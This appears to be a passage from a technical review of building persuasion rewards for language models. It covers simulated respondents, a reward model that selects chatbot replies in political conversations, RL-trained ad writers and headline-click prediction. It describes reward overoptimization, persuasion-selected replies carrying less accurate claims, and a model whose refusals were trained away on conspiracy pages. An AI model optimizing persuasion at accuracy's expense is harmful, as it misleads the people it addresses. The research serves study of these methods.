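|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.12 | 0.90 | −0.04 |

The first two columns of figures are in points on the five-point scale. Only Llama had a statistically significant bias after correction for testing six models. GPT-5-Mini had almost no bias but the second-largest errors, because its predictions were too high for some people and too low for others.

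Averaging over many simulated readers removes individual errors like these, but not errors that all of them share about a particular message. When Pohl and colleagues split the results by topic and by set of comments, they found differences between people and models that had canceled out in the overall average. A reward has to compare one message with another, and these differences can distort that comparison even though the overall bias is small.

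The results also depended on giving the models the person's real starting stance. When the models had to guess it from the profile, all six got the distribution of first answers wrong, placing too few people at the extremes. Their second answers, based on those guesses, differed systematically from the human ones. Removing personality and demographic details made no consistent difference in the three models tested this way, and these details predicted little about how real participants changed their minds.

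This result is a problem for the usual silicon sample, which relies on demographic profiles, but it is fairly cheap to address. A developer could ask a few hundred people for their views once and reuse their answers as starting points for scoring every candidate message on the topic. This works less well in a conversation, where only the first turn starts from a real answer. Errors accumulate over later rounds, which Pohl and colleagues call "simulation drift".

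Even with real starting points, the simulated readers changed their minds too often and by too little. Most of the excess changes were single steps, whereas people more often kept their first answer and moved further when they did change it. This could prevent a reward from distinguishing an argument that works from one that doesn't. Suppose one argument moves 10 real readers in 100 by two steps each, and another moves none. Their true average effects are 0.2 and 0. If 30 simulated readers in 100 move one step after reading either argument, both score 0.3, and the reward would not train a model to favor the first.

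Most of the models also put too many simulated readers at the neutral point after reading and too few at the extremes. A reward based on these readers would tend to undervalue arguments that can persuade strong opponents, because the simulated audience would include too few of them.

The simulated changes also depended on how the survey statement was worded. Gemini 3 Flash's simulated readers lowered their support for a basic income by 0.54 steps when the statement was in favor of it, but by only 0.05 when the statement was against it. Among real participants, the two drops were 0.43 and 0.36. Even if a developer tested every message with the same wording, the measured effects would still depend on an arbitrary choice that hardly affected real participants.

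Larger models generally had smaller errors within the same family. Across families, newer or more capable models weren't reliably better, and the lightweight Gemini 3 Flash did at least as well as Claude Opus 4.6.

### Asking the model as reader or as observer

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used a much larger set of records from the same Reddit forum, where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. Eight language models then judged each reply separately, playing the person who wrote the post.

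Half the replies had succeeded, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The models were right 54% to 59% of the time. Their Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. A developer who used these judgments to choose between the two replies in each pair, tossing a coin for ties, would also pick the successful reply 54% to 59% of the time. Under the normal-distribution assumptions used earlier, a proxy with a correlation of 0.27 would do about as well as the best model.

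Predicting these labels is harder than predicting average effects, which is all a reward has to do. Each label records one person's reaction, and a reply that would persuade most readers can fail to persuade the person who wrote the post. Some of the replies labeled "unsuccessful" may also have changed the poster's mind later in the discussion. A model could therefore agree poorly with these labels and still predict average effects better than the figures suggest.

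The models agreed with one another more than with people, with κ between 0.19 and 0.55. Averaging several models would therefore leave many of their errors in place, and a matching score from a second model is only weak evidence that people would agree.

Chen and colleagues also found that longer replies and replies with links did better with both people and models. However, people were more often persuaded by replies whose vocabulary differed from the original post, while replies that stayed close to it did better with the models. Replies that used "we" and "our" did worse with the models but showed no clear difference with people, and confident wording was linked to success only with people. Training on the models' judgments could therefore push a model toward long replies that repeat the other person's words and avoid new ideas.

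The largest gap between people and models was in purely emotional appeals, which succeeded 42% of the time with people and 24% with the models. But only about 1% of the replies (some 60) were purely emotional, so the gap is uncertain.

The researchers then changed the prompt so that the model was an outside observer predicting whether the reply had changed the poster's mind. All eight models judged fewer replies persuasive in this role. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged about 80% of the replies persuasive when it played the poster and about 20% when it was an observer, but its overall error rate barely changed, from 45.6% to 46.8%. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model facing an argument directly tends to give in to it, much as chatbots tend to agree with their users.

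Changing the prompt would also affect which replies a developer selected, because the success rate fell by 24 to 26 points for replies that used logical argument and by 14 to 20 points for those that didn't. The observer prompt brought most of the models' preferences closer to people's, but it weakened their response to longer replies, which was already weaker than people's. On this evidence, the observer prompt is the better starting point for a reward, but a developer would have to check it against human results.

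### Rating a message and being moved by it

A developer could ask a model directly which message is more persuasive instead of simulating a survey. Pohl and colleagues tested something close to this by having the models rank the comments as their human counterparts would. The last column of their table gives the average Kendall correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. All six values are so close to zero that chance could easily have produced them. In the best-of-n formula, a correlation of zero means choosing the top-ranked message gains nothing.

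Part of the problem was that people disagreed with one another. The average ranks of the 27 comments were close together, so there was little shared human judgment to predict. The models were much more consistent, favoring the same comments whichever person they were simulating. Using such rankings as a reward would push training in a clear and steady direction that had almost nothing to do with the readers' own opinions of the comments.

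Even a perfect prediction of those opinions might not identify the message that moves people most. Health campaigners have long pretested messages by asking people how persuasive they seem. *Development and validation of the Alcohol Message Perceived Effectiveness Scale* defines perceived message effectiveness as the target audience's rating of a message's likely impact, and actual message effectiveness as the message's ability to change attitudes, intentions or behavior. A meta-analysis, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, found a corrected correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude, and concluded that the ratings are useful for developing campaigns.

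The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe disputes that conclusion in *Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* (2019). He argues that a correlation across individuals can't show that messages rank in the same order on both measures. Suppose three people read message A, rate its persuasiveness 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, and end up with agreement scores of 50, 60 and 70. Three others read message B, rate it 3, 5 and 7, and end up at 53, 63 and 73. Across the six people, ratings and agreement have a correlation of 0.89. Yet A has the higher average rating (6 against 5), even though average agreement is higher after B (63 against 60).

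People who already support a policy tend to find arguments for it convincing, so their ratings partly measure what they thought before reading. Randomly assigning people to messages removes this problem when researchers compare the groups' average attitudes, but a message may still get a high rating for clear writing or a pleasant tone that changes nobody's mind.

Comparing attitudes after exposure appears to be a much better pretest. *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response* describes another review by O'Keefe, of 317 studies that each compared two messages. In 49 of the 60 comparisons that measured both attitudes and behavior, the message that did better on attitudes also did better on behavior. A developer using simulated respondents therefore has good reason to base the reward on their opinions of the policy, with and without the message, rather than on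 their opinions of the message.

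## A reward model trained on 56,283 persuasive conversations

Simulated respondents are useful as a reward only if they react to messages as people do. Hackenburg and colleagues instead trained a persuasiveness predictor on the reactions of real participants. They then used it to choose a chatbot's replies in live conversations and measured whether the people in those conversations changed their minds more. The tests of GPT-4 and of simulated readers compared predictions with human results, but did not use the predictions to choose which messages people received.

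### Learning from partial conversations

The training data came from the first of the three UK experiments. (According to the paper's main text, GPT-4o was the persuader in all 56,283 conversations, but according to the supplement, these conversations are that experiment's complete chat data, which came from 13 models.) Each conversation has a single outcome, the participant's attitude at the end, but the predictor had to score individual replies. So the researchers cut each conversation into partial ones (the first turn, the first two turns and so on) and fine-tuned GPT-4o to predict the eventual persuasive impact from each. At about seven turns per conversation, this gives nearly 400,000 partial conversations but still only 56,283 outcomes, each one person's noisy response.

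A model as large as GPT-4o can overfit, memorizing such noise instead of learning patterns that hold in new conversations. To discourage this, the researchers also trained it to predict whether the participant had given the latest message a thumbs-up, what they wrote next, and how they later rated the conversation for enjoyment, learning, argument quality and empathy. About half of the training conversations came with the participant's initial attitude, reasons and background.

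No two participants had the same conversation, so the data contain no case of two different replies at the same point. The model had to learn which replies work by comparing different people, which can lead to errors. Suppose chatbots tend to make concessions to skeptical participants, who rarely change their minds. The model might then learn that concessions are unpersuasive. The conversation so far reveals some of the skepticism, which reduces the problem but may not remove it. Comparisons between persuasion strategies are safer because the researchers assigned them at random.

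Neither the preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues nor the version accepted by *Science*, including its supplement, reports how accurately the reward model predicted attitude change in conversations outside its training data. Even high accuracy would not show that the model could rank 12 possible replies, because it might be predicting final attitudes from what the participant had already said. For example, a participant who writes "I hadn't thought of that" in the third turn will probably end up more favorable whatever the chatbot says next. The experiments on people tested the ranking more directly.

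### Results in live conversations

The second and third experiments randomly assigned participants to an ordinary chatbot or to one with reward-model selection. At every turn, the chatbot with selection generated 12 candidate replies (20 in the third experiment) and sent the one the reward model scored highest. The table shows the treatment effects in points.

| Experiment | Model | Ordinary replies | Selected replies | Difference |
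|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Llama 3.1 8B | 5.93 | 8.97 | +3.04 |
| Second | Llama 3.1 405B | 7.64 | 9.76 | +2.12 |
| Second | GPT-3.5 | 8.38 | 8.09 | −0.29 |
| Second | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.55 | 8.40 | −0.15 |
| Second | GPT-4.5 | 11.44 | 11.50 | +0.06 |
| Third | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.62 | 8.89 | +0.27 |
| Third | Grok-3 | 9.05 | 9.66 | +0.61 |
| Third | GPT-4.5 | 10.51 | 11.78 | +1.27 |
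| Third | GPT-4o (March 2025) | 11.76 | 12.74 | +0.98 |

The estimated average gain for the two open-source Llama models was 2.32 points (95% confidence interval 1.89 to 2.75), including versions first trained to imitate successful conversations. For the proprietary models, the average was −0.08 in the second experiment and +0.80 in the third. These results are compatible because the second experiment had far fewer participants talking to proprietary models, and its interval (−1.05 to 0.88) includes the third experiment's estimate. Weighted by precision, the average for proprietary models is +0.63 (0.21 to 1.05). The reward model therefore helped both groups, but it helped the proprietary models, which were already more persuasive, much less.

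It also had no consistent advantage in tailoring replies to individuals. When the system had the participant's profile, Llama models gained 0.89 points with selection and 0.25 without it. In the third experiment, selected replies gained less than ordinary ones, 0.35 points compared with 0.77.

When the reward model selected its replies, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg concludes that fine-tuning can make very small, widely available models as persuasive as massive proprietary ones. But the gain came from fine-tuning GPT-4o, which chose every reply the small model sent, while the small model's own weights stayed the same. Running the whole system on a laptop would require a small reward model that ranks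 replies as well as the fine-tuned GPT-4o, which the researchers did not test.

### Why imitating successful conversations added so little

The researchers also tried the more obvious method of training the Llama models to imitate persuasive conversations. They first discarded conversations by six weak models. For the rest, they predicted each participant's final attitude from the initial attitude, the issue and the person's background, and kept the quarter of conversations in which attitudes had moved furthest beyond the prediction. They trained the models on 9,270 of these. The average gain was 0.26 points, with an interval of −0.17 to 0.69, so the experiment found no reliable benefit.

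Noise in individual responses can explain most of this. Suppose the true effects of conversations have a standard deviation of 2 points and individual responses add noise with a standard deviation of 15, as in the earlier examples. The observed results then have a standard deviation of about 15.1 points. The top quarter of a normal distribution averages 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, or about 19 points here. But true differences between conversations account for only 4/229, or 1.7%, of the variance, so the selected conversations are better than average by only about a third of a point. Most would have been selected because their participants happened to move a lot. A model that imitated these conversations perfectly would gain no more than that third of a point.

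A reward model learns from equally noisy outcomes, but it can use all 56,283 conversations, including those that failed to persuade. Selection then uses the model's scores at every turn.

Imitation raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points. GPT-4o had conducted about three quarters of the conversations eligible for the training set, and in the first experiment its claims were accurate more often than those of either Llama model. The Llama models may have picked up some of its accuracy without becoming more persuasive.

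### What selection should gain

The formula r × s × m, given earlier for the gain from best-of-n selection, helps to interpret these results. To derive it, let Z be a candidate's score, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If scores and true effects are jointly normal, a candidate's true effect T can be written as

T = μ + s × (rZ + √(1 − r²) × E).

Here μ is the average true effect, s is the standard deviation of true effects, and r is their correlation with the scores. E is a standard normal variable that is independent of Z and represents everything about the effect that the score misses. Choosing the highest-scoring of n candidates raises the expected value of Z from 0 to m, the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It leaves the expected value of E at 0, because E has nothing to do with the score. The expected gain over an average candidate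 is therefore

gain = r × s × m.

For 20 candidates, m is about 1.87. GPT-4's corrected correlation in survey megastudies is 0.61. With that correlation and a spread of 2 points, the gain is 0.61 × 2 × 1.87, or about 2.3 points. With a perfect correlation, the gain would be about 3.7 points.

This calculation assumes that the candidates are independent draws and that r is the score's correlation with true effects among those particular candidates. As before, it also assumes that scores and true effects are jointly normal, which makes the score as informative at the top of the range as in the middle.

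A conversation is more complicated because the system selects a new reply at every turn. If the gains from seven turns add up, a total of 2.32 points means 0.33 per turn. Dividing by 1.63, the value of m for 12 candidates, gives r × s = 0.20. This could mean a correlation of 0.2 among replies whose true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point, or a correlation of 0.6 and a standard deviation of a third of a point. The experiment measures only the product, so it shows that the reward model's choices helped but not how well the model ranks replies.

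### Less variety, smaller gains

The same calculation for proprietary models in the third experiment gives r × s = 0.06, less than a third of the figure for the Llama models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this may be because companies train their models extensively before release, which makes the replies to a given prompt more alike and leaves the reward model less to choose from. The Llama models had only the researchers' own fine-tuning on 100,000 general conversations.

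The difference in variety wouldn't have to be large. If the proxy's errors stay the same size, r falls along with s, as in the earlier example of similar drafts. For a weak predictor, the gain is then roughly proportional to the square of s, so it would drop to about 30% if s, the spread of true effects, fell to about 55% of its former value.

The spread of the reward model's scores for each chatbot, plotted in the supplement, is relevant evidence, but a narrow spread could also mean that the reward model can't tell good replies from bad. The reward model may also have learned mainly to recognize poor replies, since its training data included conversations by very weak models, one of which had an effect of only 1.24 points. In that case, selection would help models that often write clumsy or irrelevant replies but do little for GPT-4.5. A limit on how far people can be persuaded is a less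 likely explanation, because the two most persuasive models in the third experiment gained the most from selection. The differences between individual models are uncertain, however.

The researchers consider their result a lower bound on what a reward model could achieve, because all the candidates at a given turn came from the same persuasion prompt. Of the eight prompts, the best, which emphasized facts and evidence, was about 3.8 points more persuasive than the worst, "deep canvassing", which begins by drawing out the listener's views. A reward model choosing among replies from all eight would have more varied candidates. Using the best prompt every time would be a simpler way to get part of the extra gain.

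In a separate analysis, the researchers measured how much selection can gain from more varied options. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict attitude change from the chatbot, prompt, personalization and training method. They then took the 500 conversations with the highest predictions, using only predictions for data outside the forest's training set. These had an average effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for all conversations. Much of that difference comes from choosing stronger chatbots and better prompts.

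### A mild test of the proxy

Choosing among 12 or 20 ordinary replies does little to exploit a reward model's weaknesses. At any one turn, best-of-12 selection can make a particular reply at most 12 times as likely, because the reply still has to appear among the candidates. If the reward model greatly overrated an odd kind of reply that the chatbot writes once in 10,000 attempts, that kind of reply would be available in only about 0.1% of turns and would hardly affect the average result. Reinforcement learning has no such limit and could make it the chatbot's usual reply.

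The test conversations also resembled the training data. They used the same eight persuasion prompts, and their issues came from the same broad set that had supplied nearly half of the first experiment's conversations. Some people probably took part in both, since the 76,977 participants counted across the three experiments were 42,357 different individuals. The gain of 2.32 points is therefore good evidence that the reward model works for familiar issues and typical replies, but much weaker evidence that it works for new subjects or for messages that another model has learned to write for high scores.

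### More claims, fewer of them accurate

The reward model's choices affected the factual claims in the conversations as well as people's attitudes. To measure this, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o extract every checkable factual claim, and had a version with web search rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. They counted claims rated above 50 as accurate. On 198 messages that two professional fact-checkers also assessed, the automated claim counts had a correlation of 0.87 with the fact-checkers' average counts, and the automated accuracy ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with their average ratings.

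With reward-model selection, the Llama models made 1.15 more claims per conversation, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 percentage points. The proprietary models in the third experiment made 0.32 more claims, a borderline significant difference, and their accuracy barely changed (−0.30 points). So selecting for persuasiveness doesn't always make a chatbot noticeably less accurate.

The researchers see the number of claims as a main source of persuasiveness. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in effects across all experimental conditions. But it seems to explain only a small part of the reward model's effect. At 0.30 points each, 1.15 extra claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. The reward model must also have selected for something besides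 the number of claims, such as more relevant facts or clearer explanations. Participants rated the conversations with selected replies 3.28 points higher on how much they had learned.

Larger gains in persuasiveness often came with larger losses of accuracy. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. When the prompt asked the March version for facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. Under the other prompts, it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. A reward for persuasion alone does not penalize inaccurate claims.

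### By-product or cause

False claims could be more persuasive than true ones, because a chatbot can invent whatever evidence best suits its argument. They could also be a by-product of making more claims. *How do AI models persuade?*, by the UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers worked, suggests that a model that has to supply more and more facts may run out of reliable ones and fall back on weaker material.

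Hackenburg and colleagues favor the by-product explanation for two reasons. In the second experiment, they instructed Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. This raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 percentage points compared with the ordinary instruction to use facts and evidence. Persuasion fell by 0.73 points, but that drop could be due to chance. They also compared conditions across each experiment and found that, for a given total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were never reliably more persuasive.

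Neither test is very strong. The instruction to fabricate raised the share of false claims by only 2.51 percentage points. The facts-and-evidence prompt in that experiment averaged about nine claims per conversation, so the increase amounts to less than a quarter of a false claim per conversation. The confidence interval for the change in persuasion extends up to +0.28 points, so the result is consistent with a gain of as much as 1.2 points from replacing a true claim with a false one, four times the average value of a claim.

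The chatbots compared across conditions differ in more than accuracy. The smallest model in the first experiment was accurate only 40% of the time and persuaded almost nobody. Including models like that makes inaccuracy look unpersuasive, but they may fail to persuade because they argue badly. The by-product explanation is still plausible, especially since imitation training made the Llama models more accurate without any sign of making them less persuasive.

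The two explanations have different consequences for reward design. If false claims are a by-product, a penalty for inaccuracy should reduce persuasiveness only slightly, because the model can replace them with true claims or leave them out. If false claims persuade better than true ones, the penalty will conflict with the reward, and the model will keep making false claims whenever the gain exceeds the penalty.

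### Imitation and preference training on written arguments

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, also tested trained persuaders on people, but found that imitation helped and further training on successful and unsuccessful arguments did not. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that others had modified to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to write persuasive text until the researchers trained it on web pages from conspiracy sites. They then trained it to imitate arguments from a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, which includes people's ratings of each claim before and after reading the argument.

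The last stage used Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which needs no separate reward model. The researchers paired arguments for the same claim whose recorded rating changes differed by more than 2 points. For each pair, IPO compares how much training has changed each argument's log-probability, and adjusts the model until the change for the more successful argument exceeds the other's by 1/(2τ). A larger τ keeps the model closer to its starting point.

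In October 2026 the researchers reported results for 835 Americans, each of whom read texts on ten political issues. All the model-written texts were tailored to the reader's profile, and the control group read a single neutral sentence on each issue.

| Text | Participants | Average attitude change (scale units) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence | 156 | 0.056 |
| Conspiracy-trained model | 164 | 0.103 |
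| After imitation training | 175 | 0.178 |
| After preference training as well | 176 | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 |

Imitation training produced a clear gain of 0.30 standard deviations over the conspiracy-trained model. Preference training added only 0.03 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

These results may differ from the UK results on imitation because the models had different starting points. The UK researchers began with chatbots that could already argue for a position when asked, so the chatbots had only small differences in quality to learn from imitation. Dalmiere and colleagues began with a model whose latest training had been on conspiracy pages, so learning to write an ordinary argument could account for most of its improvement.

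Several things could explain why preference training added so little. Its pairs came from the dataset the model had already learned to imitate, and the researchers suggest that little useful information may have been left to learn. The "winning" argument may also have won because of who happened to read it. Preference training used a learning rate at least ten times lower than imitation training, so it may have changed the model only slightly. The researchers chose among training settings by asking another language model whether the output was coherent, which can't identify the settings that make the trained model most persuasive.

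The study was also too small to rule out a useful benefit from preference training. The 95% interval for the effect of this training, calculated from the group averages and standard deviations, runs from about −0.05 to +0.06 scale units. The upper end is more than three quarters of the gain from imitation.

The GPT-4 result is another reason for caution, because its tailored arguments moved people no more than the neutral sentence did, whereas a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved UK participants by about 6 points. A follow-up analysis by Dalmiere and colleagues found that GPT-4 outperformed the neutral sentence by 0.127 units among people with a typical initial attitude, which is hard to reconcile with the nearly identical group averages. The researchers did not preregister the study and measured attitudes only immediately after participants finished reading. The UK tests of reward-model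 selection also had no later follow-up, although the first experiment did recontact people a month after they had talked with GPT-4o.

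## Advertising models trained on clicks

The UK reward model learned from only one noisy survey answer per conversation. Online advertising has far more data. Platforms routinely record views and clicks, so a company can train a predictor on millions of past comparisons, use it to train a model that writes ads, and test that model on live customers. Each view carries little information, so distinguishing a click-through rate (clicks divided by views) of 3.1% from one of 3.3% takes about 121,000 views of each text at the usual 80% power. But the platform doesn't have to pay anyone for those views.

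### From old ads to a reward model

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model Meta built for the Text Generation feature of its ad-buying tool. The feature suggests rewrites of an advertiser's text, which the advertiser can use, edit or ignore. The advertiser can run up to five versions of an ad. Earlier models behind the feature were trained to imitate rewrites by a larger language model and, later, by human contractors, but were not trained on how ads performed.

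The researchers took their performance data from an older feature in which advertisers themselves wrote several texts for the same ad. The versions had the same image, title and targeting criteria and differed only in their text. The researchers formed about 7 million pairs from versions with at least 2,000 views on Facebook. In each pair, they labeled the text with the higher click-through rate as preferred.

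The reward model gives each text y a score r(x, y), where x is the prompt. Training assumes that the chance of one text beating another depends on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))).

Scores of 1.3 and 1.0, for example, give the first text a 57% chance of winning. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded winners as likely as possible. A model trained to predict each text's click-through rate directly was worse at ranking similar texts.

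On pairs outside its training data, the reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time, not much better than guessing. Noise in the labels accounts for some of the errors. If two texts have true click rates of 3.3% and 3.0% and each gets 2,000 views, the better text records the higher rate only about 71% of the time, so even a perfect judge would score only about 71% on such pairs.

### Training and testing AdLlama

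The researchers then trained the 7-billion-parameter ad writer by reinforcement learning, using an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusted the writer to increase the average of

r(x, y) − β × KL − α × length(y).

The KL term measures how far the writer's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty for this change. The last term applies a penalty of α for each token (a word or part of a word), because the writer otherwise tended to produce texts that were too long.

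These penalties did not prevent overoptimization. PPO reliably raised the reward score, but after a certain number of training steps the texts became irrelevant or repetitive. The researchers therefore used a second reward model, trained on a different part of the data, and a small set of human preference judgments to choose a saved version of the model. A second reward model can expose errors that arose by chance in the first one's training sample. It is less likely to expose errors that both models learned from the same kind of ads, so the human judgments were a useful addition.

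The live test ran for 10 weeks from February 2024 and included 34,849 advertisers in the United States. Meta randomly gave about half of them AdLlama and the rest the improved imitation model. AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7%, from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%. The reported standard error implies a wide 95% interval for this increase, from 0.7% to 13%.

This is stronger evidence for learned rewards than the UK experiments, because reinforcement learning changed the writer itself and real customers then responded to its texts. It also shows that a reward model with 57% accuracy can be good enough, because the effect of even a slight tendency to favor better texts accumulates over many training updates.

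Some of the gain may have come from the number of ad versions rather than better wording. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more versions (19.9 each, compared with 16.8), and Facebook's delivery system favors the versions that perform best, so the click-through rate could rise even if the average text were no better. The test also compared AdLlama with an imitation model, so it doesn't show whether AdLlama writes better ads than the advertisers do.

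### How ordinary ad records mislead

Suppose a pizza chain's ads have a click-through rate of 4% and a mortgage broker's have 1%. A model trained on all ads together could learn that words about food attract clicks, which doesn't help the broker. Other errors would be harder to notice. If advertisers with large budgets and well-chosen audiences often write "Shop now", the model may predict more clicks for any ad with that phrase, even if those audiences would have clicked without it. Using such a model as a reward would push every ad toward the vocabulary of successful advertisers.

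Comparing texts within one ad removes differences between products, budgets and advertisers, but perhaps not all differences in audience. The older Meta feature searched for the most engaging version while the ads were running. If it showed one text mainly to people who were likely to click, that text's higher click rate would partly reflect its audience. Versions it dropped early may never have reached 2,000 views, so the training pairs may contain too few bad texts.

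Showing the versions at random solves the audience problem but not the noise. In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Alibaba showed shoppers different titles for the same product with equal probability. When a model-written title got a higher click-through rate than the human-written one, they paired the two. They trained a model on 50,000 such pairs using direct preference optimization, which, like the IPO training described earlier, needs no separate reward model. In a new live test, the trained model's titles beat human-written ones only 42.1% of the time.

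The researchers blame unreliable labels. Most products had few views, and at a click-through rate of 3%, 100 views produce only about three clicks. Many titles therefore win by chance, especially when several model-written titles compete with one human-written title. Models trained on products with at most 100 views ranked well-measured titles correctly 52.3% of the time, compared with 57.6% for models trained on products with more than 500 views.

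To address this, Alibaba ran each test twice in parallel. Pairs with the same winner both times got full weight in training, and the others got half. Pairs with larger gains also got more weight. With these weights and a more varied set of candidate titles, the system's titles had a click-through rate 1.11% higher than human-written ones.

### Predicting randomized headline tests

Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, compared models trained on clicks with models that were only prompted. Their main data came from Upworthy, a news site that showed visitors randomly chosen headlines for the same article between January 2013 and April 2015. They excluded a period with a known randomization problem and compared only headlines that shared an image and lead paragraph.

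They trained on tests from before October 1, 2014 and evaluated on later ones. Where a later test contained headlines with significantly different click-through rates, they took the most clearly separated pair. This gave 2,892 pairs, and each model had to pick the headline with the higher click-through rate.

| Model | What it learned from earlier tests | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Nothing | 53.7% |
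| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Nothing | 62.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Ten similar pairs in each prompt | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Nothing | 72.1% |
| Simple classifier on sentence embeddings | Trained on results | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Fine-tuned on clicks | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned on clicks (two best methods) | 86.5–87.4% |

The fine-tuned 0.6-billion-parameter model was 11 points more accurate than Opus 5.5, a far more capable general model. The most accurate method separated the appeal of the article from that of the headline:

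log-odds of a click = article appeal + headline score.

It estimated the article's appeal separately for each test, so a headline got no credit for introducing a popular story. AdLlama's paired training data served the same purpose.

Picking between headlines with clearly different results is easier than choosing among ordinary drafts, and about a third of the later tests had no clearly different pair. Across all later tests, which averaged more than four headlines each, the best model's top choice was the actual winner 47.0% of the time, compared with 25.1% by chance. The gap between 87% here and 57% for AdLlama's reward model is partly due to Jung and An keeping only pairs with statistically significant differences, which makes their labels much more reliable.

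The split by time shows that the models could predict later tests, though only for the same site and much the same audience. In a stricter version, the simple classifier was trained on tests from before late June 2013 and evaluated on tests from 2015. Its accuracy fell by 3.3 points, but training on an equally small sample of recent tests also lowered it by 1.9 points, so the age of the data mattered little. The archive is public, so the Qwen model might have memorized it, but when given the first half of a headline, it completed the rest exactly only 0.17% of the time, and it reproduced winning headlines no better than losing ones.

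Persona panels were no better than direct questions. On a sample of 600 pairs, a mixture of eight personas run on Sonnet 5.5 was right 71.0% of the time, compared with 70.2% for Opus 5.5 without personas. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026) compared a panel of ten personas with a single generic reader on Upworthy headlines, and the panel ranked the headlines less accurately. Asking models which headline got more clicks worked better than asking what they would click (68.0% compared with 65.5% for Sonnet 5.5, and 61.4% compared with 51.1% for the smaller Haiku 5.5). This observer prompt had a similar advantage in the study of Reddit replies.

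Training on behavior didn't always help as much. Jung and An also predicted which of two videos a person would watch for longer, using videos that an app had inserted into feeds at random. A fine-tuned model with only the captions was right 56.2% of the time, close to chance. On news clicks, where the models also had the person's earlier clicks, the fine-tuned model and Sonnet 5.5 were about equally accurate. For likes on short videos, when both models had descriptions of the images, the fine-tuned model was right on 78% of 200 new videos and Sonnet 5.5 on 58%. The data on news clicks and video likes came from platforms whose recommendation systems decided what people saw, so a trained model may partly have learned those systems' choices.

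### Simulated readers and headline effects

Headlines with a question mark tended to lose in the Upworthy tests. Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning favored them, and Opus 5.5 predicted less than half of their disadvantage. The fine-tuned models learned the disadvantage from the click data. A developer who used Qwen3-8B as a reward without fine-tuning it would train a headline-writing model to use question marks, which tend to reduce clicks.

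*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) measured the same effect in 417 Upworthy tests. Phrasing the headline as a question lowered the click-through rate by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini predicted a drop of 0.045 points, or 39% of the measured drop. GPT-4 overestimated effects in survey experiments, so no single correction factor works for both settings.

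Simulated readers have erred in the other direction when rating headlines. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) used OpenAI's o3-mini to replace emotional words in ten opinion headlines from the liberal outlet MSNBC with milder ones, such as "attack" with "criticism". The change had no significant effect on 176 Republican readers, whose trust in the headlines rose by 0.05 points on a seven-point scale (interval −0.07 to 0.17). The trust ratings of simulated readers with the same demographics and attitudes rose by 0.27 points, and readers simulated with five other models also responded significantly.

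A second experiment by Feroz and Kunst reframed the headlines more thoroughly, and this did increase conservatives' trust. The simulated conservatives generally responded in the same direction, though more strongly on some questions, but three of the six models wrongly predicted that the new headlines would put liberals off. Simulated readers could therefore have identified the more effective rewrite, but they would also have rewarded word swaps that had no effect on human readers.

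### Simulating a company's experiments

*Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) tested simulated customers on 67 past marketing experiments at Amazon. Each simulation used 1,000 agents, each with a profile from a real customer in the original experiment. The agents saw both versions of an ad in random order and decided whether to click. Their choices predicted the direction of the effect correctly 70% of the time.

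The predicted effects were far too large, with an average error several times the typical real effect. The researchers also sorted the real and simulated results into likely gains, likely losses and unclear cases. The real and simulated categories matched in 41% of the experiments, compared with 33% by chance.

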